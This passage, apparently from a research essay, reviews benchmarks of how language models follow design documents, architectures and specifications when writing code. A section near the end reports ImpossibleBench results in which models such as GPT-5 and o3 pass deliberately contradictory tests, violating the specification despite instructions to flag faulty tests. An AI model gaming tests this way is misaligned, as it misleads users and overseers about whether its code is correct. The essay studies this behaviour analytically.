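The results with step-by-step reasoning are good evidence that the familiar meanings of the symbols caused many of these errors. When Llama reasoned step by step, its score with new symbols rose from 12% to 56% in the K notation, but its score with swapped meanings went from 4% to 3%. GPT-4o-mini showed the same pattern, rising from 8% to 38% with new symbols and falling from 6% to 2% with swapped meanings. Step-by-step reasoning should have helped if the swapped programs were merely laborious, but not if the model treated "+" as addition at every step.

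Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish an arithmetic slip from an answer based on the ordinary meanings. Counting the wrong answers that match the standard rules would measure the effect of convention directly.

New symbols are also an imperfect control. A new-symbol program still computes something sensible, such as a square root, so a model might guess the result from the program's general shape, whereas a swapped program usually computes nothing recognisable. A closer control would write the swapped programs in new symbols, for example by replacing each "+" that now means subtraction with an unfamiliar character. The model would then have to perform the same calculation without any familiar meaning to override.

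In another task, the model lists the rules needed to execute a single statement. Thimmaiah and colleagues also attribute the drops in accuracy on this task to reliance on familiar meanings, but the evidence is weaker. In the K notation, new symbols lowered accuracy more than swapped meanings did in 8 of the 15 settings they tested, and less in only 5, so unfamiliarity could explain much of the loss.

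Unfamiliarity also matters more in long programs. On computer-generated programs with a median of 794 lines, GPT-5-mini solved 51% under the standard K rules, 23% with new symbols and 14% with swapped meanings. Most of the drop appeared with new symbols, which don't conflict with familiar meanings. Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose score had barely changed with swapped meanings in short programs, solved 69% under the standard rules, 49% with new symbols and 26% with swapped meanings.

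The researchers ruled out some simpler explanations. In multiple-choice questions, they asked the models to match formal rules to English descriptions, and drew most of the wrong options from closely related rules. Most models scored near the maximum for all three versions of the language, so they were able to read individual rules. Results varied little between repeated runs, with a standard deviation of at most 5.2 percentage points.

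They also checked whether the rare characters did badly only because they take up several tokens each. Replacing them with single-token symbols didn't help GPT-4o-mini. (This check is less tidy than it looks. It gives the model's original step-by-step score in the K notation as 18.1%, while the main results give 38%.)

Marinov and colleagues gave open coding models the easier task of predicting whether a program would run or stop with an error, and if it stopped, which rule it had broken. The models still did especially poorly with both swapped meanings and new symbols. But the swap is a weaker test here because four of the five error types, such as a `break` outside a loop or an undeclared variable, don't directly involve the swapped operators. A model could ignore the swap and still recognise these errors. The new symbols, by contrast, replace words such as `break` and `while`.

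### How far executing rules resembles implementing a design

PLSemanticsBench measures how often models follow supplied definitions that conflict with their habits, and the results range from almost never to almost always. The strongest models from 2025 were the least affected by the conflict, so later models may well do better. But the benchmark asks models to execute programs, not implement designs, and either task could be harder.

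The conflict is much stronger in the benchmark. Nearly all the code a model has seen uses "+" for addition, whereas some real systems probably let a payments module save records. The model must also apply the benchmark's altered rules constantly, since one misread operator can make the final answer wrong. A design rule about database access matters only at the few points where the program saves something. A model that fails on swapped operators might therefore follow an unusual design rule quite easily.

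In other respects the benchmark is easier than coding from a design document. Its prompts tell the model to use only the supplied rules and to assume they are correct. The symbols in each program show where a rule is needed, and each program has one correct result. A design document leaves most decisions open. When the model writes the code that accepts a booking, it has to apply, without being prompted, a sentence from many pages earlier that affects where the booking may be saved. A model that handles swapped operators correctly may still fail to do this.

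The practical overlap is greatest where a design redefines something familiar. Thimmaiah and colleagues mention operator overloading, a feature of languages such as Python and C++ that lets programmers give "+" a new meaning. A design document can similarly redefine an ordinary word, for example by defining a "customer" as a company rather than a person.

### Difficulty and reasonable doubt

A model can have a low sensitivity score without having relied on surface patterns. The unusual design may be harder to build. When only payments can write to the database, orders has to pass each booking to payments to be saved, which requires an extra interface and more code. The model may also have a good reason to doubt the rule. The document makes orders responsible for accepting bookings and deciding their status, so a competent engineer might think "Only payments writes to the database" is a mistake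 and ask before building it.

A comprehension question separates misreading a rule from failing to apply it. The experimenter gives the model the document and asks which module may write to the database. If the model answers "orders", it has misread the rule. If it correctly answers "payments" but its code lets orders write to the database, it understood the rule and didn't apply it. The question belongs in a separate session, because asking it before the coding task would remind the model of the rule.

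The experimenter can check whether the extra work causes the failure by trying a conventional rule that requires the same work. For the booking service, the document could include a fourth module, records, with the rule "Only records writes to the database." Orders would again have to hand over each booking, but to a separate storage module, which is a common design. If the model's code hands bookings to records but not to payments, the extra work isn't the obstacle.

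It is harder to rule out that the model doubts the changed rule is correct, though instructions can reduce that doubt. PLSemanticsBench tells the model to treat the rules as correct, so doubt is a weak explanation for failure there. Miceli-Barone and colleagues gave no such instruction in their main test, although the swap was valid Python with only one possible meaning. In a design document, the experimenter could give a reason for the changed rule, such as an auditor's requirement that one module keep all financial and booking records. The original document would then need an equally prominent reason for letting only the orders module write. Otherwise, a higher score might only mean that the added sentence drew attention to the rule.

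The experimenter should also remove any tests that assume the old rule, since the model would otherwise have to choose between the document and the tests. The model also needs a way to express doubt, such as a comment in the code or a note alongside it. A program that keeps the writes in orders and explains that the rule looked like an error still breaks the rule, but it shows that the model read the rule and noticed the conflict. The experimenter should count such programs separately from those that break the rule without explanation.

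## Do models build the modules and relations a design prescribes?

A rule edit tests whether a model responds to one sentence. A design document also states which modules exist, what each one contains and which others it may depend on, and a researcher can check the finished program against all of this.

Functional tests can't show whether a program has the modules and relations its design prescribes. Canedo had Claude Sonnet 4.6 build the task-management service three times from its requirements, without the architecture. Each program handled all 25 routes and ran a working demonstration, but none contained the shared event channel that the architecture prescribes.

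### Measuring how a program is organised

The simplest measure counts matching names. He and colleagues compare the generated code with a reference program and average this share over all projects:

```
Match = reference names found in the generated code / all names in the reference
```

A program that contains three of four reference classes scores 0.75, and any extra classes it invents cost it nothing. Module F1, which Sas and colleagues use, also penalises the extras:

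```
Precision = shared modules / modules in the agent's program
Recall    = shared modules / modules in the reference program
F1        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

The precision, recall and F1 scores exclude modules that the agent had to create because the tests import them. Suppose the reference version of a booking service has the modules orders, payments, notices and storage, and the experimenter tells the agent to create orders. The agent builds orders, payments and helpers. Without orders, precision is 1/2, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.40. Counting orders would raise F1 to 0.57, even though the agent was given that name.

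Both measures depend on names, so a program with the right organisation and different module names would score zero. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) avoids this by asking which functions sit together. It takes every pair of functions that both programs define:

```
ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

S = pairs that share a module in both programs
E = A × B / N, the value of S expected by chance
M = (A + B) / 2
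A, B = pairs that share a module in the reference, and in the agent's program
N = all pairs
```

Identical groupings score 1, and random ones score about 0. The three-module booking service has two functions in each module, so its six functions make 15 pairs. Three of these pairs share a module in the reference. If the agent moves one payments function into orders, four pairs share a module in its program, and two pairs do in both. E is therefore 0.8, M is 3.5 and the index is 1.2 / 2.7, or 0.44. One misplaced function lowers the index this much because the program is so small.

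| Program (invented) | Module F1 | ARI | Only orders writes to the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right design, all modules renamed | 0 | 1 | Yes, once the renaming is undone |
| One payments function moved into orders | 1 | 0.44 | Yes |
| Payments saves its own records | 1 | 1 | No |

The third program breaks the design's only explicit rule but gets full marks on both measures. Neither measure covers relations between modules, so those need separate checks.

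To check dependencies, an analysis tool can record each import as an arrow from one module to another and compare the arrows with the permitted ones. *ContextCov* builds such a graph to find imports that cross layers, circular dependencies between modules, and files in the wrong place. In the code editor VS Code, for example, shared utilities belong in the lowest layer, but an agent working on one feature may put them next to that feature. A tool can also check inheritance, in which one class is declared a special kind of another, by recording an arrow from each class to its parent. Precision and recall then apply to arrows instead of names.

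A strict import check can make trivial faults look serious. *Quantitative Analysis of Technical Debt and Pattern Violation* (2025) looked for outside dependencies in the domain layer, the part of a program that should hold only business rules. It counted violations in four of five programs by Llama 3, one of five by Claude 4.5 and none by GPT-5.1. Llama 3's programs imported the database code directly into the domain layer, while Claude's one violation was an import of `time`, which didn't tie the layer to any other part of the program. Five programs per model are also too few to rank the models.

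### Class diagrams against code skeletons

DesBench, a set of 30 Java projects by He and colleagues, varies how much of the design a model receives. The projects average six or seven classes and about 190 lines of code. Each has a description of its subject, three to six functional requirements, a class diagram in PlantUML (a text notation), a reference program and 15 to 31 tests. The code skeleton is the reference program with the bodies of its core methods removed.

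All five input settings include the description and the requirements. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1-671B, the strongest of the seven models:

| Added to the description and requirements | Class names matched | Method names matched | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 37% | 0.00 |
| Method names | 73% | 91% | 0.00 |
| Class diagram | 98% | 88% | 0.03 |
| Code skeleton | 100% | 99% | 0.54 |
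| Class diagram and code skeleton | 100% | 99% | 0.50 |

No other model scored above 0.02 with the diagram alone. With the skeleton, five of the other six scored between 0.20 and 0.39. The exception was a 7-billion-parameter model whose code rarely compiled in any setting.

He and colleagues conclude that models handle low-level designs well but struggle to understand high-level ones. They suggest that the models were trained on little PlantUML and, more importantly, lack the unwritten conventions for turning a diagram into code. But the scores are weak evidence for a failure of understanding, because one wrong name can fail a project. If a project's tests call 25 methods and the model has an independent 88% chance of getting each name right, it would get all 25 right only 4% of the time. At 99%, it would do so 78% of the time. The figure of 25 is invented, and real naming errors probably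 cluster, but naming alone could account for much of the gap between 0.03 and 0.54.

The skeleton also supplies things that the diagram leaves to convention, such as simple methods for reading a class's fields. In one project, the diagram gave a class a list of courses, and the tests called `getCourses()` to read it. Java programmers routinely write such a method for each field, and the prompt asked for them, but a 70-billion-parameter model left this one out and the test didn't compile.

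The skeleton also contains the classes, their fields and their parent classes, so most of the relations are in place before the model starts. Completing it successfully shows that a model can write method bodies within someone else's structure, but the model has had little opportunity to build that structure itself. This may also be why adding the diagram to the skeleton made little difference, changing pass@1 by between −0.04 and +0.07 across the seven models.

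The individual failures are more informative about relations. One project is a system for reviewing conference papers, in which the same person may submit a paper, review others and co-chair the event. The design uses the role object pattern. Each `User` holds a list of `UserRole` objects, and `Author`, `Reviewer` and `CoChair` are subclasses of `UserRole`. Someone who both writes and reviews papers is one user with two roles, and the program can add a third later.

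DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B made the three roles subclasses of `User` instead. A Java object cannot change its class, so an author in this version cannot become a reviewer. To make the same person a reviewer, the program would need to create a second, unconnected user.

The mistake barely lowers the match score, because the names `User`, `Author`, `Reviewer` and `CoChair` all appear in the code. A score based on inheritance would be zero, since the project's design has three inheritance links and the model replaced all of them. The model may have defaulted to a more familiar design in which each sort of person is a kind of user, but one example isn't enough to establish that.

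Another failure is harder to classify. In a system for customers' applications, DeepSeek-R1-671B wrote code that added an application to the customer's list whenever the program set the application's customer. The test also added it to the list, so the program counted the application twice and returned a total of 11,000 instead of 5,500. He and colleagues attribute this to the model misreading the associations in the diagram. But programmers often write code that updates both sides of an association together, and the model may have followed this reasonable convention when the reference program didn't.

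DesBench does score relations in a different task, where the models draw class diagrams from the requirements. Two of the researchers compared these diagrams with the reference by hand. DeepSeek-R1-671B reached an F1 of 0.85 for classes, 0.83 for inheritance and 0.72 for associations. Those scores measure how well a model designs a program. To measure how well a model follows a design, researchers could make the same comparison on code that it writes from a supplied diagram, and the result wouldn't depend on whether every method name matched. It would also be worth testing newer models this way, since the ones in DesBench date from November 2023 to January 2025.

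### Rebuilding libraries from their design

Sas and colleagues started from existing code. For each of 29 Python libraries, two language models, Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.5-122B, wrote design documents from a map of the library's internal dependencies and a few project files, such as the README. A coding agent based on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next then rebuilt each library from these documents without access to the original code.

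Whether or not the agent received the requirements and architecture, it received the statement of intent, 30% of the tests and an interface contract, which lists the modules, classes and functions that the tests import. The agent ran three times for each combination of library, condition and document-writing model, which produced 340 usable runs.

| Measure | Intent only | Requirements and architecture added | p-value |
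|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests passed | 33.7% | 35.8% | 0.160 |
| Module F1, outside the contract | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.005 |
| Agreement on which code sits together (ARI) | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.160 |

The p-values are corrected for testing three outcomes, and only the change in module F1 is significant. Module F1 rose in 17 of the 24 libraries that had modules outside the contract. Most of the improvement came from recall, which rose from 0.51 to 0.63, meaning the agent recreated more of the original modules. Precision rose from 0.63 to 0.69.

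Since F1 counts matching names, the agent might have copied module names from the documents. It did build 70% of the modules that the documents named, compared with 58% when it had only the intent. Sas and colleagues argue that copying isn't the whole explanation, because libraries whose documents named more modules didn't improve more. Qwen's documents named 45% of the modules outside the contract and Gemma's 30%, but the difference between their F1 gains, 0.12 and 0.08, wasn't significant. With only 24 libraries, though, a moderate relationship could easily go undetected.

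A rough calculation supports their argument. The documents named about 38% of the modules outside the contract, averaged over the two writers. If the agent built 12 percentage points more of those, recall would rise by about 0.05. It rose by 0.12, so more than half of the gain seems to come from modules that the documents never named. (The averages cover slightly different sets of libraries, so this split is approximate.) The documents may still have suggested those names indirectly. An agent that reads about a separate caching component will probably call the file `cache.py`, and so might the original developer. In that case the agent would have used the design's division into parts, and the names would match because of ordinary naming habits.

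Recall for named and unnamed modules, reported separately, would settle how much copying contributed.

The co-location result gives no sign that the documents improved the grouping of code. Agreement was already 0.92 without them, which left little room for improvement, and with them it fell in 13 libraries and rose in 6. The index also covers only public classes and functions that both programs define outside the contract, so it leaves out any that the agent never wrote or gave another name. The documents therefore changed which modules existed, but the code that both programs shared was mostly in corresponding places with or without them.

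Unfinished programs make all three measures harder to interpret. In 69% of runs, the agent used all 1,000 of its allowed steps, and it passed only about half of the tests it could see. A missing module may mean that the agent rejected that part of the design or that it ran out of steps first. Agents ran out of steps about equally often in the two conditions (68% and 70%), so the step limit is unlikely to have produced the F1 gain by itself. But a nearly empty file counts as much toward module F1 as a finished module. An agent with a list of components could create the files early and gain recall without building much inside them.

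The libraries are public, so the agent may also have seen them in training. Sas and colleagues point out that any such memory affects both conditions and should cancel out in the comparison. That holds only if the longer documents don't help the agent recognise the library. A description of the library's components might lead the agent to reproduce the original code, including modules the description doesn't name.

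Editing a rule in the architecture document, for example to move a responsibility from one module to another, would test whether an agent follows the document or remembers the library. An agent that remembers the library would tend to return to the original design. The comparison should also include dependencies. Sas and colleagues used a dependency map to produce the documents, but their structural measures cover only module names and how code is grouped.

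### Recent agents under explicit architectural rules

*Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) tests whether agents can follow a layered architecture when they build a web service from scratch. The service has the same 19 operations in every task, and 291 assertions test its behaviour. The plainest task specifies only a web framework. The other tasks add one to three requirements: a particular database, a particular library for accessing it, and a pattern called Clean Architecture. This pattern divides the code into four layers, which handle requests, business logic, data access and data definitions. Each layer may depend only on the one below.

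Eight combinations of model and agent software, using models such as GPT-5.2, Kimi-K2.5 and MiniMax-M2.5, passed more than half of the assertions on the plainest task. The share they passed fell by 30 percentage points on average when all three requirements applied. Adding the architecture alone lowered it by 9.1 points, compared with 14 to 19 for specifying a database, so the architecture wasn't the main cause of the drop.

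The agents seem to have kept the required layout but lost some of the behaviour. Among the runs that passed the tests under these extra requirements, at most 0.7% broke one of the structural checks. When Dente and colleagues scored every run that broke a check as zero, no combination's average fell by more than 2.7 points. Runs that passed almost no assertions barely affect that drop, so it is weak evidence of how their code was organised.

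The architecture check is lenient, however. It requires folders for three of the four layers, accepts several common names for each, and looks for imports that point upwards. The task also restricts use of the data-access layer to the business-logic layer, which is the rule most like "Only orders writes to the database". A request handler that imports the data-access code directly would break this rule, but the check would allow it because the import points downwards.

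The layers are also conventional. Many web services already have folders called `routes`, `services` and `models`, so a high compliance rate is hard to interpret without comparison runs that omit the architecture.

Canedo provides that comparison for a less common design. When Sonnet 4.6 was not given the architecture, it built no event channel in any of three programs. When it was given a prose document describing the architecture, an automated check found all nine expected components in each of three programs. A separate run of the same model, acting as a judge, rated adherence to the architecture at 3.00 out of 10 without the document and 7.67 with it. Some of that increase is automatic, because the judge marked the first three programs against a design the agent had never seen. But the appearance of the event channel is good evidence that the document changed what the agent built.

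An agent could create an event channel just because the document names one, so a conflict in the design shows more clearly whether the agent also applied the rule behind the channel. When someone comments on a task, the person assigned to it must be notified, but the comment service doesn't have that person's name and isn't allowed to request it from the task service. Agents with the prose document found various workarounds, such as having the router, which receives outside requests, publish the event again with the missing name. Some silently broke the rule. The best programs written from diagrams and numbered constraints had the router supply the name when it created the comment, which followed the rule without a workaround. Canedo doesn't count how often each solution occurred, but the case is useful because no keyword in the document gives the answer.

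It also shows why import checks are not enough on their own. In 11 of the 90 programs in the main experiment, the automated check found no forbidden imports, but the judge gave rule compliance 5 or less out of 10. Some of these programs coordinated services through the router, and others passed one service to another at start-up, the loophole in the import rule described earlier. The three programs written without any architecture also had no forbidden imports, and their automated compliance score was 96.8%. The check and the judge disagreed most about Gemini 2.5 Pro with typed code interfaces. Its programs scored 100% on the automated check but averaged 4.50 with the judge, the lowest judge average of the 30 combinations of model and format.

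The judge may be wrong in some of these cases. It gave one program full marks for rule compliance despite a forbidden import that the automated check had found. When GPT-5 re-marked about 30 of the programs, its compliance scores averaged 1.27 points higher, and their correlation with Sonnet's was only 0.37. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026) found a similar weakness across 109 open-source projects. The strongest models were over 90% accurate overall and did well when a decision was explicit and visible in the code, but models struggled with interactions between several modules. Experimenters who use a model as a judge therefore need people to check a sample of its scores, especially for rules that span modules.

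Format mattered much less for Sonnet, the strongest model, whose average scores for the five formats differed by only 0.17. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 5.58 with prose and 7.25 with a formal description of the routes. Gemini 2.5 Flash left out two thirds of the routes when it worked from prose, but included all of them when it worked from typed interfaces. As with DesBench's skeletons, a weaker model did better when the document already looked like code. Each combination had only three programs, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

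In *CodeSpec*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that agents lose track of textual designs during long sessions. Their system has the agent plan which functions a new feature needs and how they connect, then turn the plan into executable checks. One set tests whether each function exists, whether the planned relations hold and whether data passes between the functions as intended. Another set tests how the functions behave. The agent runs both sets as it works and repairs what fails.

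On 200 tasks that add features to existing software, agents using DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 49.9% of the relevant tests with this system and 46.1% with a system that keeps its architecture plan as text. The difference is modest, given that each figure has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Canedo cites a much larger difference from the same work for complex tasks, 71.8% against 43.8%. Neither comparison shows directly that the code followed its design more closely, because both use functional tests and the behaviour checks may have produced part of the gain.

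Such checks could still help people who want compliant code. But an experiment on how a model reads a design document would have to hide the checks from the agent, which could otherwise fix each reported violation without understanding the rule behind it.

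## In what ways does generated code depart from its specification?

A score for passed tests or matching modules shows how far a program departs from its specification, but not what went wrong. Only some kinds of failure suggest that the model relied on surface features. If a booking program gives no refunds, the model may have written a stock booking program and ignored the refund requirement, or it may have stopped before reaching that requirement.

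### How often agents fail to meet requirements

In *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) counted such failures in whole projects and sorted them by type and cause. Their benchmark, E2EDevBench, has 50 Python projects dating from the start of 2024 to early 2025, averaging 19 source files and 2,000 lines of code. For each project, a language model drafted a requirements document from the code and README file, and people then corrected it. Coding agents had to build the project from that document alone and were given no interface, code skeleton or tests.

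Each agent chose its own interfaces, so the original tests couldn't run on its code. A separate agent adapted the tests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used the results and the code to mark every requirement as implemented or not. It did this three times, and a requirement counted as implemented only if Gemini marked it so each time. Three graduate students also marked 546 of the requirements. They agreed with Gemini on 76 to 84% of them, nearly as often as they agreed with one another (78 to 88%).

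The researchers compared three ways of dividing the work. In the first, a single agent did everything. In the second, a developer agent wrote the code and a tester agent tested and repaired it. The third added a designer agent, which first turned the requirements into a design document for the other two.

| Agents (requirements implemented) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 43.0% | 48.5% |
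| Developer and tester | 53.5% | 45.5% |
| Designer, developer and tester | 32.8% | 22.6% |

The best result was 53.5%, but the agents clearly failed on only about 28% of the requirements. The figures imply an average of 58.5 requirements per project. All three times, the judge marked 31.3 of these as implemented and 16.1 as not implemented. Its marks for the other 11 were inconsistent.

Memorised code probably contributed little to these scores. Agents implemented 42% of the requirements for projects from early 2025, which should be too recent for Gemini's training data, and 40% for the older projects.

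Zeng and colleagues then took a random sample of 1,000 unmet requirements from the Gemini 2.5 Pro runs. They classified each failure twice, once by the fault in the program and once by its cause in the agent's record of work. Each time, a language model proposed a category and people corrected it.

| Fault in the program | Share |
|---|---|
| The feature was complete but incorrect | 34.1% |
| The feature was missing | 32.4% |
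| Only part of the feature was there | 18.1% |
| The feature relied on another part that was missing or broken | 15.3% |

| Cause in the agent's work | Share |
|---|---|
| It overlooked the requirement | 27.9% |
| It misinterpreted the requirement | 22.2% |
| It relied on another feature that didn't work | 21.0% |
| It handled only the simplest case | 12.5% |
| It tested its work inadequately | 5.7% |
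| An early design decision made the feature impossible | 5.6% |
| The task was technically too difficult | 3.2% |
| It lost track of information or plans in a long session | 1.9% |

(The paper's text gives 21.7% for partly built features and 5.6% for technical difficulty, but only the figures in its tables add up.)

The paper's tables only partly support its conclusion that agents fail mainly by omitting requirements and checking their work poorly, and that incorrect code is a smaller problem. Overlooked and misinterpreted requirements account for half of the causes, but incorrect features were the most common fault, and inadequate testing caused few of the failures. The shares are approximate, since features that relied on a broken part make up 15.3% of failures in one table and 21.0% in the other.

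### Omitted requirements

Surface matching could cause omissions, because a model that reproduces a typical program will leave out whatever typical programs lack. If so, the missing requirements should mostly be unusual ones. Zeng and colleagues didn't sort requirements by how unusual they were, so their results don't show whether this is true.

Their data are better explained by the agent stopping too early, which leaves much of the design unbuilt even if the agent read the document correctly. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the single agent used an average of 80 of the 200 steps allowed and wrote only 209 lines of code. With the weaker Flash model, it took 153 steps, wrote 533 lines and met more requirements. Zeng and colleagues suspect that Pro tends to declare a task finished too early.

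A tight limit on steps has a similar effect. *FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to add large features to existing Python projects or build them from scratch. On a subset of 30 tasks, raising the limit from 50 steps to 100 increased the share of tests that Gemini 3 Pro passed from 22.9% to 43.8%. Raising it to 500 brought the share only to 45.1%, so a shortage of steps explained many of the failures at 50 steps but few of those at 100.

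Chance also plays a large part. When Zeng and colleagues ran the developer and tester three times with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 796 requirements passed in all three runs and 526, about 18% of all the requirements in the benchmark, passed in only one. Some of this variation comes from the judge, but an agent that meets a requirement in one run and misses it in the next can evidently meet it. A single omission is therefore weak evidence about how a model reads a specification.

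### Misread requirements

A misreading is better evidence of surface matching when it turns an unusual design into a familiar one. The DesBench model did this when it made authors and reviewers kinds of user instead of roles that one user can hold. If the errors don't consistently favor familiar designs, difficulty or unclear wording is the more likely cause.

Unclear wording can make a reasonable choice look like an error. "Notices sends the customer a confirmation" doesn't specify whether the confirmation goes out when the orders module accepts the booking or after the payment succeeds. If the agent chooses one reading and the judge expects the other, the choice will count as a misinterpretation. Such cases probably explain some of the disagreements between the graduate students, although the students judged whether code met each requirement, not what the requirement meant. Before an experiment,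 several engineers could interpret each requirement independently, and the experimenter could rewrite any that they interpret differently.

Only 10.4% of the failures in E2EDevBench clearly concern structure. In these, the code violated a required architecture or interface, for example by using the wrong inheritance. This low figure isn't evidence that agents handle structure well, because the benchmark's documents mainly describe features and so gave agents few opportunities to break a structural rule.

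Code may also depart from its specification because an agent follows a design document too faithfully. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the workflow with a designer agent did worst because the developer agent treated the design document as authoritative and reproduced its mistakes, even though it also had the original requirements. This has some support, since Gemini 2.5 Pro spread its programs over 13.7 files on average with a designer and 6.6 without one. But Flash's score also fell sharply, even though it used just over four files either way. The researchers didn't compare the finished code with the designs. The designer may have left requirements out, or the extra document may have been a distraction. Repeating the experiment with designs that people had checked would show how much of the loss came from errors in the design.

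### Rules that hold in one module and fail in another

Suppose the booking service's design document requires every module to store times in UTC, the international reference time. The orders module does so, but the notices module stores confirmation times in the server's local time. Since the agent followed the rule in the orders module, it can't have missed it completely.

None of these benchmarks measures how consistently an agent applies one rule across modules. The nearest evidence comes from FeatureBench, where a typical addition to an existing project spans about 16 files. Claude Opus 4.5 fully solved 11% of the 200 tasks. The model's most common error was a `NameError`, which Python raises when code uses a name it can't find, often because an import is missing. Zhou and colleagues attribute these errors to models that edit one file without restoring the references it needs from others.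 Other errors arose when the model guessed the interface of a component in another file instead of reading that file.

Errors such as missing imports usually arise because the model didn't keep its files consistent with each other, so they don't show that it failed to follow a rule in the specification.

Agents can also break a working module while repairing another. In *Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-driven Annotation and Evaluation* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents built 50 Python projects from requirements documents and then tried to fix the faults that an automated judge reported. Pass rates fell after the repairs for two models running in a simple agent with basic tools, from 69.2% to 56.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 40.1% to 24.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Fu and colleagues attribute the drops to local changes that disrupted other modules.

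The software around a model, as well as the model itself, can evidently affect how well it keeps track of a project. The same Claude model's pass rate rose from 56.7% to 70.3% when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. Eight of the twelve combinations of model and agent software improved after repairs.

Zeng and colleagues attributed only 1.9% of failures to lost information or plans. But their method would miss many inconsistent applications of a rule because it assigned one category to each requirement. A rule that failed in one module out of ten would probably be classified as partly built or incorrect.

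Uneven compliance can also result from ordinary errors, because a small chance of a mistake adds up when a rule applies in many places. If the agent were forgetting the rule, compliance would instead fall as the session went on. With surface matching, compliance should depend on vocabulary, so the agent would store times correctly in modules whose descriptions mention times or dates and make more mistakes elsewhere.

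### Relevant passages that share no words with the task

A design document might require that "anything that identifies a customer" stay out of the log files. Many pages later, another section requires a record of every failed payment, and the model writes code that logs the customer's phone number. The rule applies here, but it doesn't contain the words "payment", "failed" or "phone".

*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can find a relevant passage when it shares few words with the question. Earlier tests hid a fact in a long, irrelevant text and asked a question about it. The question often repeated words from the hidden fact, so a model could find the answer by matching them. *NOLIMA* removes most of this overlap. For example, the hidden sentence might say that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might ask which character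 has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

GPT-4o answered 99.3% of the questions correctly with short texts but 69.7% with texts of 32,000 tokens. The high score on short texts shows that it had the necessary knowledge and usually failed on long ones because it didn't find or use the relevant sentence. Small models do much worse. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 30.6% to 4.0%.

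The drop with length could occur because longer texts are harder in general, but the lack of shared words may also make the sentence harder to find. When Modarressi and colleagues restored the shared words, models answered far more reliably at the same length. They also found that irrelevant sentences could hurt performance if they shared words with the question. This is good evidence that models use shared words to locate information.

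Passages can distract a model even when no one planted them. *UNREAL* (2026) added passages to NOLIMA questions while always keeping the correct one. Passages that a search method had selected as relevant lowered scores more than the same number of random passages did. A long design document contains many passages of this kind, such as several pages about payments that don't mention the rule about log files.

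*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that models perform worse on longer texts even when they can retrieve everything they need. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) instead identifies finding the right passage as the main difficulty. It adapts NOLIMA so that a model has to cite the sentence that supports its answer, which helps to distinguish failing to find a passage from failing to use it. An experimenter could similarly require a coding agent to cite the rules behind each module. But this might also lead the agent to look for rules it would otherwise have missed, so some runs should omit the requirement.

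NOLIMA uses questions about stories, and GPT-4o, one of the models it tested, is now an older model. A question also prompts the model to look for something in the text, whereas nothing prompts a coding agent to look for a rule about customers while it writes a log entry. An agent has the advantage of being able to search the design document again, but a search for "payment" or "log" may find only the passages that contain those words.

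### Tests that contradict the text

Agents often receive tests along with a specification, and the two can conflict. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such conflicts deliberately. One task asks for a function that counts the integers in a range that are divisible by a given number and have as many even digits as odd ones. For one set of inputs the correct count is 2, but the researchers changed the test to expect 3, so only code that violates the specification can pass.

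The researchers altered 103 competition problems and 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in Python projects. They made two versions of each task, one with a single expected result changed and one with an added test that contradicted an existing test. For the SWE-bench tasks, they discarded any altered tests that the original solution or the unmodified program passed.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one test's expected result had been changed and 54% of those with contradictory tests, although it had been told to stop and explain any faulty test. It passed only 2.9% of the competition problems with one changed result. More capable models generally passed more often, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 passed less often than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

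The instructions and the available options made a large difference. The table shows how often two models passed tasks with contradictory tests.

| Tasks and instructions | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition problems, loosest instructions | 92% | Over 85% |
| Competition problems, told to stop if a test is wrong | 1% | 33% |
| SWE-bench, told to stop if a test is wrong | 54% | 49% |
| SWE-bench, also able to hand the task to a person | 9% | 12% |

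The specification and tests were the same within each pair of rows, so clearer task wording can't explain GPT-5's lower rates. These rates suggest that GPT-5 could recognise the contradiction and that the instructions changed how it responded. The failure therefore concerns which source the model prioritised, and is poor evidence of surface matching.

Agents may sometimes depart from the specification because they misunderstand the request. An agent might reasonably assume that the tests reflect what the user wants, and the loosest instructions told it both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, which was impossible because the two conflicted. But confusion can't explain all of the departures, since GPT-5 and o3 still passed the tests on more than 85% of the competition problems when the instructions asked them only to implement the specification and leave the tests unchanged.

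Training that rewards passing tests is another plausible cause. Zhong and colleagues suspect that training with coding tools explains why more elaborate agent software usually increased the rates. They couldn't test this because they had no comparable model without such training. Task difficulty is a less likely explanation, since models passed the altered tests more often when the original task was easier.

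Hiding the tests reduced the rate almost to zero but also lowered scores on the original tasks. Visible tests can supply information that a specification lacks. In FeatureBench, access to the tests raised the share of tasks solved from 20% to 63% for GPT-5.1-Codex and from 10% to 60% for Gemini 3 Pro. Those tests agreed with the specification, so the gains don't show how often the models used the tests to clarify the text and how often they fitted their code to the tests alone.

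A worked example in a design document could conflict with a rule in the same way. But *ImpossibleBench* altered only tests, and a model may be less likely to follow an example in the document than a test it can run.

### Behaviour that nobody requested

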